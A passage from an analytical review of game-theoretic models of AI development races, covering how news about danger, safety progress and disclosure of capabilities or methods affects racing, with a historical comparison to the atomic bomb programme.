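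The rules of the game suggest one reason. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59. A single unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. Allowing for a possible setback, that is worth about 103 on average when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 when it is 90 per cent. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of half a step is certain to win, so the higher risk hardly changes the temptation to play an unsafe round.

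Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later. Their regression suggests slightly more unsafe play in that group, but the difference is not statistically significant, and one of their chart captions gives the opposite direction.

Among the other patterns in choices from the second round onwards, the clearest was that players tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so. The coefficient for a rival's unsafe move in the fullest regression was 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just played safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Position in the race had a coefficient of −0.296 per step (p = 0.048). When both players had just played safe, each step ahead was associated with odds of choosing unsafe development that were about a quarter lower.

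These results are exploratory, meaning Fernández Domingos and Han chose the analyses after seeing the data. Researchers who try enough analyses will find some that pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance, so these results are better treated as hypotheses for a new experiment. The response to a rival's unsafe move deserves more weight than the effect of position, because it appears in every version of their main regression that tests for it. But in another regression, of the type they had planned, its coefficient is only 0.282 and just misses the 5 per cent threshold.

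The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. If the regression leaves out each player's first move, the p-value for position rises from 0.048 to 0.113. The direction of the association also depends on the player's previous move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the coefficients imply slightly more unsafe play by those who were ahead. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

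The same problem affects the response to rivals, since each choice depends on everything both players did earlier. In a better test, the experimenters would control one player's moves and vary them at random. The players would also share a danger. In this experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so players had no reason to fear a rival's carelessness the way AI developers do.

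## Learning how dangerous the technology is and which safety work applies

AI developers share much of the danger that each creates. A developer that learns the technology is more dangerous than it thought therefore has a reason to slow down, and to hope that its rivals do too. A finding about which approach works might also slow the race, because safety researchers would then know what kind of system they have to make safe. Both effects counter the pressure to speed up, but either can reverse and add to that pressure instead.

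### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Once either firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster at every moment, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

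A firm's profit grows at a rate $\alpha$ for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate $\beta$ for each unit of its rival's. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, both firms' profits grow at a rate of 1 if they both race, and at a rate of $g$ if they both move at the speed of the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Research costs nothing in the model, so the danger is the only reason to slow down.

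Suppose the disaster rate is the same number, $\lambda$, everywhere above the threshold, and let $r$ be the rate at which firms discount future profits. For two firms that start level with the threshold, each unit of current profit is worth

$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

The disaster rate works like extra discounting, because a firm may not survive to collect its later profits. Racing adds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to profit growth but also adds $\lambda$ to the effective discount rate. If $\lambda$ is lower than the gain in growth, the firms can't keep pacing, because either would do better by starting to race, even if the other then raced too.

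A second cutoff applies when the rival races whatever the leader does. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, it escapes the danger until the rival catches up, but it gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ in profit growth. This is more than the cost of slowing down together, because the rival's progress keeps reducing the leader's profit. If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, the leader slows down anyway. A race in which both firms always go at full speed is then no longer an equilibrium (a set of plans that neither firm would gain by changing alone).

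| Disaster rate above the threshold | Threshold speed 0.5 (cutoffs 0.5 and 1.0) | Threshold speed 0.9 (cutoffs 0.1 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Racing only | Racing only |
| 0.15 | Racing only | Either |
| 0.3 | Racing only | Pacing only |
| 0.7 | Either | Pacing only |
| 1.2 | Pacing only | Pacing only |

At a disaster rate of 0.3, racing is the only equilibrium when the threshold moves at a speed of 0.5, but it is not an equilibrium when the threshold moves at 0.9. With the faster threshold, a firm that races is faster than one that paces by only a tenth of its top speed, which is too little to justify the danger.

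The table is based on the assumptions that each firm's plan depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold, and that each firm can see the other's capability. Pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

### Why a firm's interest in survival restrains it

The danger depends on whichever firm is more capable, so a firm that is level with a rival can't make itself safer just by slowing down. It has to rely on the rival's wish to survive. If it pauses, the rival becomes the leader, and when the danger is high enough, the leader would rather stay at the threshold than risk its own profits. The firms in this model don't care about harm to others. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they did.

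Between the two cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. With a threshold speed of 0.5, a disaster rate of 0.7 and a discount rate of 1.5, each firm gets 1.00 if both pace and 0.83 if both race, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. In a similar case from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that paces until a racing rival catches up, then resumes racing, earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. Because that gap is small, a modest penalty for racing might be enough to persuade the leader to pace.

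In Tan's race to deploy, by contrast, the size of the catastrophe did not affect the decision. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the players in that model choose before the race begins. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold back in the middle of a race. Their earnings seem to matter more than timing, because they keep earning while they hold back, whereas Tan's second-placed developer gets nothing. A company with large profits from its current products has more to lose from a disaster than one whose whole value depends on winning the race.

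### What news about the danger does

Suppose the threshold moves at 0.9 and both firms race because they believe the disaster rate above it is 0.05. If they learn that the rate is 0.3, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

News that the danger is low instead encourages firms to race, which can make a disaster more likely. Firms that pace exactly at the threshold run no risk. If they learn that the disaster rate above it is 0.05 rather than 0.3, they start to race, and the chance of a disaster within ten periods rises from zero to 39 per cent.

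Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that firms know the disaster rate, which real developers don't. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.1, with a threshold speed of 0.5 and a discount rate of 1.5. The average rate, 0.6, is above the lower cutoff, so firms that knew the rate was 0.6 could pace. But racing is worth 1.67 if the rate is 0.1 and 0.63 if it is 1.1, for an average of 1.15, while pacing is worth 1.00. Firms that don't know the rate therefore race. The possibility of a low rate strongly influences their decision because that is the case in which they expect to survive to collect the profits.

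A study that established which rate is correct would have an even chance of ending this race and could not make it worse, since the firms are already racing as fast as they can. If the two possible rates were instead 0.3 and 1.5, firms that didn't know which was correct would be better off pacing together, and learning that the rate was 0.3 would start a race.

Developers may also learn that the threshold is lower than they thought, so that their existing systems are already well past it. This can encourage racing. With a threshold speed of 0.9, a disaster rate of 0.3 and a discount rate of 1.5, the model's equations imply that two equally advanced firms will pause if they are less than about 0.24 units past the threshold, where a unit is the progress a firm makes in one period at top speed. If they are further past it, they keep racing, because pausing would mean forgoing too much growth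 and facing the danger for too long while safety caught up. Learning that systems past the threshold are more dangerous makes the firms more willing to pause. If the disaster rate is 1.0, they will pause at up to 0.56 units.

News of either kind may arrive slowly. Amodei argues that because researchers can't see clearly inside AI models, they struggle to find definitive evidence of serious risks and to know how dangerous the models are. The philosopher Toby Ord expects the evidence to become clearer as systems improve. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes his view that leaders who can see a threat to their own families and countries may respond out of self-preservation. This assumes that the danger will appear on a small scale before it appears on a large one.

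Some developers might not slow down even then. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people alive today, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A developer who reasons this way would need much worse news before slowing down.

### Knowing what to make safe

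In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours pacing. With a disaster rate of 0.3, pacing becomes possible once the threshold's speed reaches 0.7, and the racing equilibrium disappears above 0.85. Learning which approach works could make the threshold move faster by letting safety researchers concentrate on the right kind of system. This is an inference from the model, because Fudenberg and Koh hold the threshold's speed fixed and don't say what determines it.

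Suppose safety researchers divide their time equally between two approaches, and work on one is useless for the other. If they learn which approach works and all move to it, useful safety work doubles in speed, say from 0.45 to 0.9. At a disaster rate of 0.3, that doubling moves the firms from racing only to pacing only.

Few researchers seem to have made exactly this argument, though some rely on part of it. Shah and colleagues focus Google DeepMind's safety plan on the current approach because they expect it to continue. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports Amodei's view that current models have made safety research much more productive over the past few years. Amodei's claim is about having these models to work with, which is close to knowing the approach but not the same. Gan adds that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

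In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to cap the monthly disaster rate and delay development by no more than a year. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes about 17 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. The limit on delay means development can last at most 30 months in total, so the regulator can meet both goals only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. If only half of that research applied to the winning approach, no policy could meet both.

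Knowing how productive safety research is would also reduce what customers lose through caution. A regulator that has to allow for the possibility that this research is unproductive needs a long period of learning before development starts, and under one of Gan's policies customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that productivity was as high as Gan assumes, it could shorten the learning period to 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent.

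More time may not help if safety work addresses the wrong problem. In Gan's other model, which has three laboratories, each month of delay gives safety knowledge time to grow but also adds a month of danger from the systems already in use. Without useful learning, delay only adds danger. This matters for proposals to slow capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, such as the one in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

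### Why capability work may keep its lead

A finding that helps safety researchers will usually help capability researchers too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cutoffs depend on the difference between a firm's top speed and the speed of the threshold. Suppose that, in the example where useful safety work doubles from 0.45 to 0.9, the same finding also doubles the firms' top speed from 1 to 2. The difference then grows from 0.55 to 1.1, which raises the cutoffs from 0.55 and 1.1 to 1.1 and 2.2. This doubles the range of disaster rates that allows only racing, even though safety still moves at the same fraction of top speed. A finding favours pacing only if it adds more to the speed of safety work than to the speed of capability work.

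There are reasons to doubt that it would. When laboratories crowd onto one approach, as in the example of two laboratories, they speed up capability work. AI tools help both capability and safety research, and Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* observed that code models were already making AI researchers more productive and could make the transition to advanced AI especially fast. Gan's scenario assumes, without measurement, that by the end of development the best models make capability research ten times as fast for the same computing power, while the productivity of safety research stays constant.

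In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the safety work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, safety research might still be far behind even if concentrating on one approach doubled its speed.

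Even very fast safety progress doesn't always end a race. If danger builds gradually as firms move beyond the threshold, a fast-moving threshold keeps racing firms close to safety, so racing puts them in little danger. With a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's equations imply that racing remains an equilibrium whenever the disaster rate rises by less than 4 per unit of distance past the threshold, however close the threshold's speed is to the firms' speed. Safety progress restrains developers more when danger jumps suddenly at the threshold.

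### When a follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) examines when a state deploys a technology it doesn't yet understand. In its model, two states learn about the technology at random intervals. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough to have one, deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. The technology is safe once a state reaches the highest level of knowledge.

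A simplified case shows how enmity and the chance of winning can tempt the follower to deploy. The follower is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 39 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of losing. A win is worth 0, a disaster −1 and a loss $-e$, where $e$ is the follower's enmity. Waiting is therefore worth $-e$ and deploying is worth $-0.11-0.5e$, so the follower deploys if its enmity is above 0.22. If its chance of winning is only 4 per cent and the risk of disaster is unchanged, it deploys only if its enmity is above 0.73.

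The most dangerous follower is therefore one that hates to lose and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues find that such a follower may become more careful if it catches up, because with more knowledge it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. In one illustration, the chance of disaster per attempt falls from 11 to 1 per cent. The leader may also deploy early to win before a reckless follower causes a disaster. A follower waits when enmity is moderate or when it is weak, and the race then becomes more dangerous if the follower catches up.

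A tie meant certain disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but states in Stafford and colleagues' model can wait for knowledge that makes the technology safe. Learning that a rival is ahead should therefore be most worrying when enmity is high and the follower has a version ready to deploy.

In their model, partial progress on safety can also make a disaster more likely. At an enmity of 0.3, if the most powerful available version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, the safest equilibrium is one in which both states wait while one is behind, and deploy only a weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Safety research that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall risk of disaster. Further improvements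 would reduce the danger, since the states would already be deploying their most powerful versions. When enmity is high, states are more willing to take the risk even without the research, so it is less likely to increase the danger.

This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's result that a lower disaster rate favours racing. In their model, faster safety research restrains firms by moving the threshold closer to where the firms would be if they raced. Research that only makes a dangerous system somewhat less dangerous encourages them to race. The same laboratory may produce both kinds of progress, so anyone predicting the effect of a safety finding has to specify which kind it is.

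### Releasing first, or letting a rival find out

In Stafford and colleagues' model, the race ends when somebody wins or causes a disaster, but AI companies release one product after another and can learn from what happens to their rivals' products. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies that can each release a system now or test it first and decide later. A release shows whether the system is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't.

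Suppose two companies are each developing a system that has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns its maker 100 in each of two periods if it has no competitor, and an unsafe one costs its maker 435 in liability. A company that releases now, alone, has an expected first-period payoff of $0.8\times100-0.2\times435=-7$. Testing would reveal for certain whether the system is safe, so the two companies together would do best to wait.

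But if both systems prove safe, a company that releases first later keeps 60 per cent of the market instead of 50. If the two systems' flaws are unrelated, both are safe 64 per cent of the time, so the head start is worth 6.4, which is less than the early loss of 7. A company that expects its rival to wait will therefore wait too. If it expects its rival to release, it will also release, because the two would share the early loss. Choi and colleagues call this second outcome a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

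If the systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, both are safe 80 per cent of the time. The head start is then worth 8, and each company releases early whatever the other does. Learning which approach works could have this effect, because companies that converge on one approach are likely to build more similar systems.

Companies may also wait when their systems are similar. If tests are unreliable, a company can learn from a rival's release whether its own system is safe without releasing it, so each may let the other go first. In the general version of the model, when the chance that a system is unsafe is fairly low, companies release earlier than would maximise their joint profit. When the chance is higher, they wait for each other too long. When it is higher still, no company would release early even if they coordinated.

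Learning that the technology is more dangerous than they thought can therefore lead developers to stop rushing to release and wait for someone else to have an accident first. But this depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. A company can learn from a rival's faulty product, but not from a disaster that puts every company out of business.

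## Deciding what to disclose, and to whom

A laboratory with a new result can disclose part of it and withhold the rest. If it finds a way for a model to keep learning after training, for example, it could announce that it has succeeded, publish the method, show how capable its best system has become, or report the dangers it found in testing.

Announcing a result shows rivals and investors that the goal is feasible, or that one approach works. This changes how hard developers race overall, and matters most to outsiders who had doubted that success was possible. Publishing the method lets followers skip work the leader has already done, which changes the balance between them. Evidence of how capable the laboratory's systems are also affects that balance, but only by changing what rivals believe. A report on dangers mainly affects safety spending and the disaster rate, and the people who need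 it most may be regulators and safety researchers rather than competitors.

In practice, it is hard to disclose a model's risks without also disclosing its capabilities. Rivals who read a warning that a model can break into well-defended computer networks also learn that such a model is possible.

### Who knows how capable each developer is

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues model, the highest score always wins. With two teams and an enmity of 0.9, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1.9. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1.

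Making capabilities public can lower or raise the leader's safety level, depending on how close its rival is. With capabilities of 1.4 and 1.3, the leader learns that its rival is close behind and cuts its safety level from 0.74 to 0.11. With capabilities of 1.0 and 0.1, it learns that its rival is far behind and raises its safety level from 0.53 to 1.

The table averages the disaster risk over all possible pairs of capabilities, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and the top of the range.

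| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0 to 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, and a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams with similar capabilities. If capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be similar than to both be weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous. Public knowledge is safer in the last row, where capabilities vary little and enmity is low.

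In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the weaker side sometimes wins, which makes public knowledge look better. An earlier version of their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, which uses the values in the table's second row, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when decisiveness rises above about 6. At that level, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 65 per cent of the time.

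Luck has a strong effect on states that know they are evenly matched, because a small cut in safety no longer wins them the race. States that know only their own capability respond less because they expect a larger gap between their score and their rival's, so a little more luck hardly changes their chances at first. Luck also lets reckless weak states win more often.

The figure of 6 is specific to those values. If luck plays no part, they make the private and public risks almost equal, whereas a range of 0 to 3 would make the public risk about twice as high.

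Even learning only one's own capability never makes either race safer on average. The second row shows why. When luck plays no part, teams that know nothing all choose a safety level of 0.80, but once each team learns its own capability, even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.76. Weaker teams cut safety more, which brings their scores closer to those of strong teams. The scores then cover a range of 0.68 instead of 1.44, so a team that cuts safety slightly overtakes about twice as many possible rivals, and strong teams cut too.

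Testing can also reveal dangers, a benefit neither model includes, so a developer would be unwise to stop testing its own AI systems.

The comparison also assumes that all developers' capabilities become public at the same time. A developer that could choose what to disclose would want to reveal a large lead to discourage its rivals, but hide a small one. If rivals expect this, they will take its silence as a sign that the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to later research.

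### How soon rivals must find out

States in those two models choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. Developers that can respond to each other can also use information about position to enforce a slower pace. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how soon the information has to arrive for this to work.

Two firms advance at the same speed as the safety threshold, and each plans to race if it sees the other do so. But each firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys a system, a fixed time after building it. A firm that starts racing therefore gains a lead during this lag, and it keeps that lead permanently if its rival then races at the same top speed.

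Let $L$ be the lag, and keep the earlier symbols: $r$ for the discount rate, $g$ for the threshold's speed, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on its profits, and $\lambda$ for a constant disaster rate above the threshold. For each unit of current profit, breaking away is worth

$$\frac{1-e^{-aL}}{a}+\frac{e^{-aL}}{b},\qquad a=r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda,\quad b=r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda.$$

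The first term is the profit earned while the rival is still pacing, and the second is the profit earned after both race. Developers keep pacing if this total is no more than the value of pacing forever, $1/(r-g(\alpha-\beta))$.

With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, a threshold speed of 0.5 and a discount rate of 1.5, pacing is worth 1.00. The table gives the longest lag, in periods, at which pacing survives. A firm at top speed makes one unit of progress per period.

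| Disaster rate above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | None |
| 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 1.41 |
| 1.00 or more | Any |

Faster information makes a difference only at intermediate levels of danger. If firms think the danger is low, they race even when they can see each other perfectly. Fast information doesn't guarantee restraint either, because with any lag, both firms racing at full speed also remains an equilibrium.

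Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that follows a laboratory's internal progress. The evaluator could tell rivals whether the laboratory has kept to the agreed pace without revealing how its systems work.

This advice conflicts with the conclusion of Emery-Xu and colleagues that private knowledge is safer in the final stages of a race, when decisiveness is high. Developers would also most want to check that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace in those stages. The case for being open about how far along each developer is becomes stronger if developers can respond to a breach in time, but secrecy may be safer if all they can do is skimp on testing.

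### Why firms hide a method that works

In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, Song and Zhao model a two-stage race in which nobody knows whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and collect a first prize, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. If the firm waits, it works on the second stage alone for a while, but the rival may also solve the first stage and take half of the first prize.

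Early in the race, disclosure can pay only if

$$p_1H>p_2\mu,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prizes, $H$ is the rate at which the rival would solve the first stage, and $\mu$ is the rate at which a firm solves the second. The left side reflects the danger of having to share the first prize, and the right side reflects the advantage of working alone on the second stage.

Later, a firm that has had no success is close to giving up, so a rival that has succeeded has a reason to keep quiet until that firm leaves. Suppose the prizes are 60 and 40, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the other firm has also secretly solved the first stage. Disclosing is worth 72.5 and hiding is worth 87.5, because a firm without a solution would soon leave and the successful firm would win both prizes. In equilibrium, firms therefore disclose early successes and hide later ones.

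In a race to advanced AI, the final prize could be far larger than what a laboratory earns by publishing an intermediate result. If so, the condition would fail from the start, and Song and Zhao's reasoning suggests that laboratories would hide their successes throughout the race.

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that a firm may also hide a success so that its rival keeps wasting time. Suppose developing a product takes four years on average with an old method. A new method takes 20 months on average to discover, and developing the product with it then takes another year. Firm A has discovered the new method and firm B has not.

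If B knows this, it should stop looking for the new method and use the old one, which gives it a 20 per cent chance of beating A. If B doesn't know, it keeps looking, and its chance is just under 19 per cent.

A could instead patent the method and license it to B. This would end the race sooner and save both firms running costs. But B will pay only for what it gains over its 20 per cent chance, so telling B about the success weakens A's bargaining position. If each firm's running costs are 1 a year, Kim and Poggi's equations imply that A does better by hiding the method when the prize is above 49.

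That figure applies when A is certain to keep the right to use its secret method if B later patents it. If the chance of keeping that right is below about 89 per cent, both firms are willing to patent and license the method, however large the prize.

The example also shows that announcing a success shortens the race much less than licensing the method does. The race lasts 19.8 months on average if both firms hide their successes, 19.6 if they announce a success but keep the method to themselves, and 16 if they license the method. The announcement has little effect because both firms already know that the new method is possible. When firms doubt that it is possible, as in Hussain's race, the announcement alone can multiply their spending.

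### What happened when patents came out earlier

An American law of 1999 provides some of the best field evidence on the effects of publishing technical methods. It required most patent applications to be published 18 months after filing, whereas before they had stayed secret until the patent was granted. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate that the law made applications public about a year and a half earlier. To isolate the law's effect, they compared the American patents with European "twins", patents on the same inventions that the law did not affect.

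After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Patents in related but distant areas overlapped more, while very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that firms learned from each other and wasted less effort duplicating each other's work.

In the working-paper version, Hegde and colleagues also report that research spending rose after the law at firms whose patents had taken longer to be granted, which had more secrecy to lose. Spending rose by 4 per cent for each standard deviation of extra delay. This figure compares more exposed firms with less exposed ones, so it does not measure how much total research grew.

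The comparison may understate the effect of publication, because European law already required publication after 18 months. Anyone willing to read the European counterpart could have learned about the invention without the American law. The effect might be larger for inventions with no foreign patent, although the American law let applicants keep those secret until grant.

For AI, the direction of these results is more useful than their size. A patent discloses how an invention works but forbids rivals to copy it, which gives them a reason to try something different. A laboratory that publishes a training method without a patent gives them no such reason, so they might converge on the published method instead of moving apart as the owners of very similar patents did.

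CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*, a column by the researchers about their study, uses the findings to challenge a bill that would restrict early publication. Its argument is persuasive for ordinary inventions, where faster progress is welcome.

### Openness about methods in AI

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expects open science and open source code to speed up AI modestly and to bring competitors closer together. Competitors who all have the same algorithms differ only in their computing power and data.

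In a close race, the leader can't be careful without risking its lead. Suppose a method for controlling an AI can be built only after the rest of the system works, and takes six months to add. A leader that is a year ahead can add it and stay ahead, but one with rivals a month behind would lose the lead to a less careful developer. The same goes for a safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable.

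Bostrom also expects safety research to be fairly open whatever the laboratories decide, so a general increase in openness would help capability research more than safety research. But he notes that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

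Gan reaches a more favourable result for sharing that is complete and instant. If the three laboratories in his model publish every capability finding immediately, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, which removes the reward for arriving first. Each laboratory's research brings the shared arrival date forward and adds to a shared danger. A change in one laboratory's research affects both by a third as much as the same change by all three would, so each laboratory weighs speed against danger in the same proportions as the industry as a whole.

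As a result, the laboratories slow to the coordinated pace and put 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research. If Gan removes the prize for speed but keeps the laboratories' research separate, the figure is 0.33 per cent, because each laboratory still ignores two thirds of the danger its own research adds.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. Laboratories publish findings after a delay, they keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The delay alone could matter a good deal, because in Gan's main case a three-month head start still raises a laboratory's odds against each rival by about a quarter.

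Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to. In Bostrom's scenario, competitors share most of what they know, but one can still win by adding the last piece in private, whereas in Gan's the laboratories have nothing private to add. Partial sharing may therefore be worse than either full secrecy or full sharing, because it narrows the gap between rivals and still leaves them something to race for. Gan's result would also not follow if one laboratory published everything while the others kept their secrets.

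### Sharing as part of a bargain

A leader can also offer knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries are not diverting it to weapons.

If the leader only paid the follower to stay out, the follower would have to trust it to keep paying. A follower that stopped all research would soon be too far behind to threaten to resume racing if the payments ended. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to make that threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The pact can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

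When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. A plausible reason is that a follower close behind would refuse the pact because its chance of winning is good, and a leader far ahead has too little to fear to offer one. If so, the two sides would need evidence of how large the gap is before they could bargain.

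What the leader shares also matters. Discoveries in medicine or energy would reward a follower without helping it much in the race, but general methods for training better models could help it develop the system it had agreed not to build.

### Reports on danger, and what the law requires

News of high danger can end a race and news of low danger can start one, so it matters which results developers publish. A developer that can choose has a reason to publish the reassuring ones. A rule that requires developers to publish every result prevents this selection, but it can't ensure that they look hard for problems.

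Safety techniques are better candidates for open publication than most findings. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and a project's goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations. The exception is a technique that makes a dangerous system only somewhat safer. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, such a technique can tempt states to deploy the system.

Two American state laws mainly require disclosure about risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a safety framework, and to report incidents within 72 hours.

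Neither law requires a developer to publish its methods or announce a breakthrough, and both reveal little to rivals about unreleased systems. California's law does require developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so officials may learn something about a laboratory's position that its competitors don't. This makes disclosure less likely to set off a closer race. But competitors also can't use the information to hold each other to a slower pace, so a government that wanted a slower pace would have to enforce it itself.

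Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Gan, each company agrees to have an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord does not require the companies to publish the audit results.

The table gives the most likely effects of each kind of disclosure.

| What a developer discloses | Likely effect on racing effort | Likely effect on safety | Conditions |
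|---|---|---|---|
| That something works | Rises, mostly among those who doubted it | Worse if many new developers join | The news is a surprise, and those who hear it can afford to compete |
| How it works | Followers catch up and often spend more | Worse, because the leader has less room to pause | Sharing is partial or delayed; complete and instant sharing by everyone could slow the race |
| How far along it is | Falls if the gap is wide, rises if it is narrow | Better if luck matters a lot or rivals can enforce a slower pace; worse if the race is close and decisive | Rivals believe the evidence and receive it in time to respond |
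| What the risks are | Falls if the danger is greater than expected, rises if it is smaller | Better if the report helps others prevent accidents | Developers publish bad results as well as good ones, and reveal little about methods |

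## Checking the prediction against weapons, science and industry

Past races offer a rough test of these predictions, because technical news usually coincides with other events that could also affect how hard people race. The report that made an atomic bomb look practical reached Washington about two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and either could explain why American spending rose. Each case below therefore covers what people learned, what they did next, and what else might have made them do it.

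### The atomic bomb in Britain and America

In 1939 physicists knew that uranium nuclei could split and release energy, but not how much uranium a bomb would need. The French physicist Francis Perrin estimated about 40 tons, or 12 with a casing that reflected neutrons back into the uranium. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt that August described a bomb that a ship could carry into a port but that might be too heavy for an aircraft. The American government's first grant for the work was \$6,000.

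In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. In their memorandum, they also warned that German scientists might have had the same idea, and that the best reply to such a bomb would be the threat of another. The memorandum therefore gave its readers a promising approach and a reason to fear a rival at the same time.

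A British committee code-named MAUD spent the next year checking the idea. In July 1941 it reported that a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of about 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material could be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took these findings to Roosevelt in October. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had treated a bomb as a distant prospect in May, but in November it reported that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough.

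By then the government had approved about \$300,000 of uranium research, according to the physicist Henry Smyth's official history, published in 1945. Roosevelt approved full-scale construction in June 1942, and the project had cost about \$2 billion by the end of 1945.

Bush's group decided to step up the research on 6 December 1941, the day before Pearl Harbor, so American entry into the war can't explain that decision. But entering the war probably explains much of the later program's scale, since a country at peace would hardly have spent \$2 billion on an untested weapon.

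The Frisch and Peierls estimate that started this work was also too low by a factor of about eighty. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Effort followed what people believed about feasibility, and they were right that a bomb was feasible despite the error.

### Germany's decision in 1942

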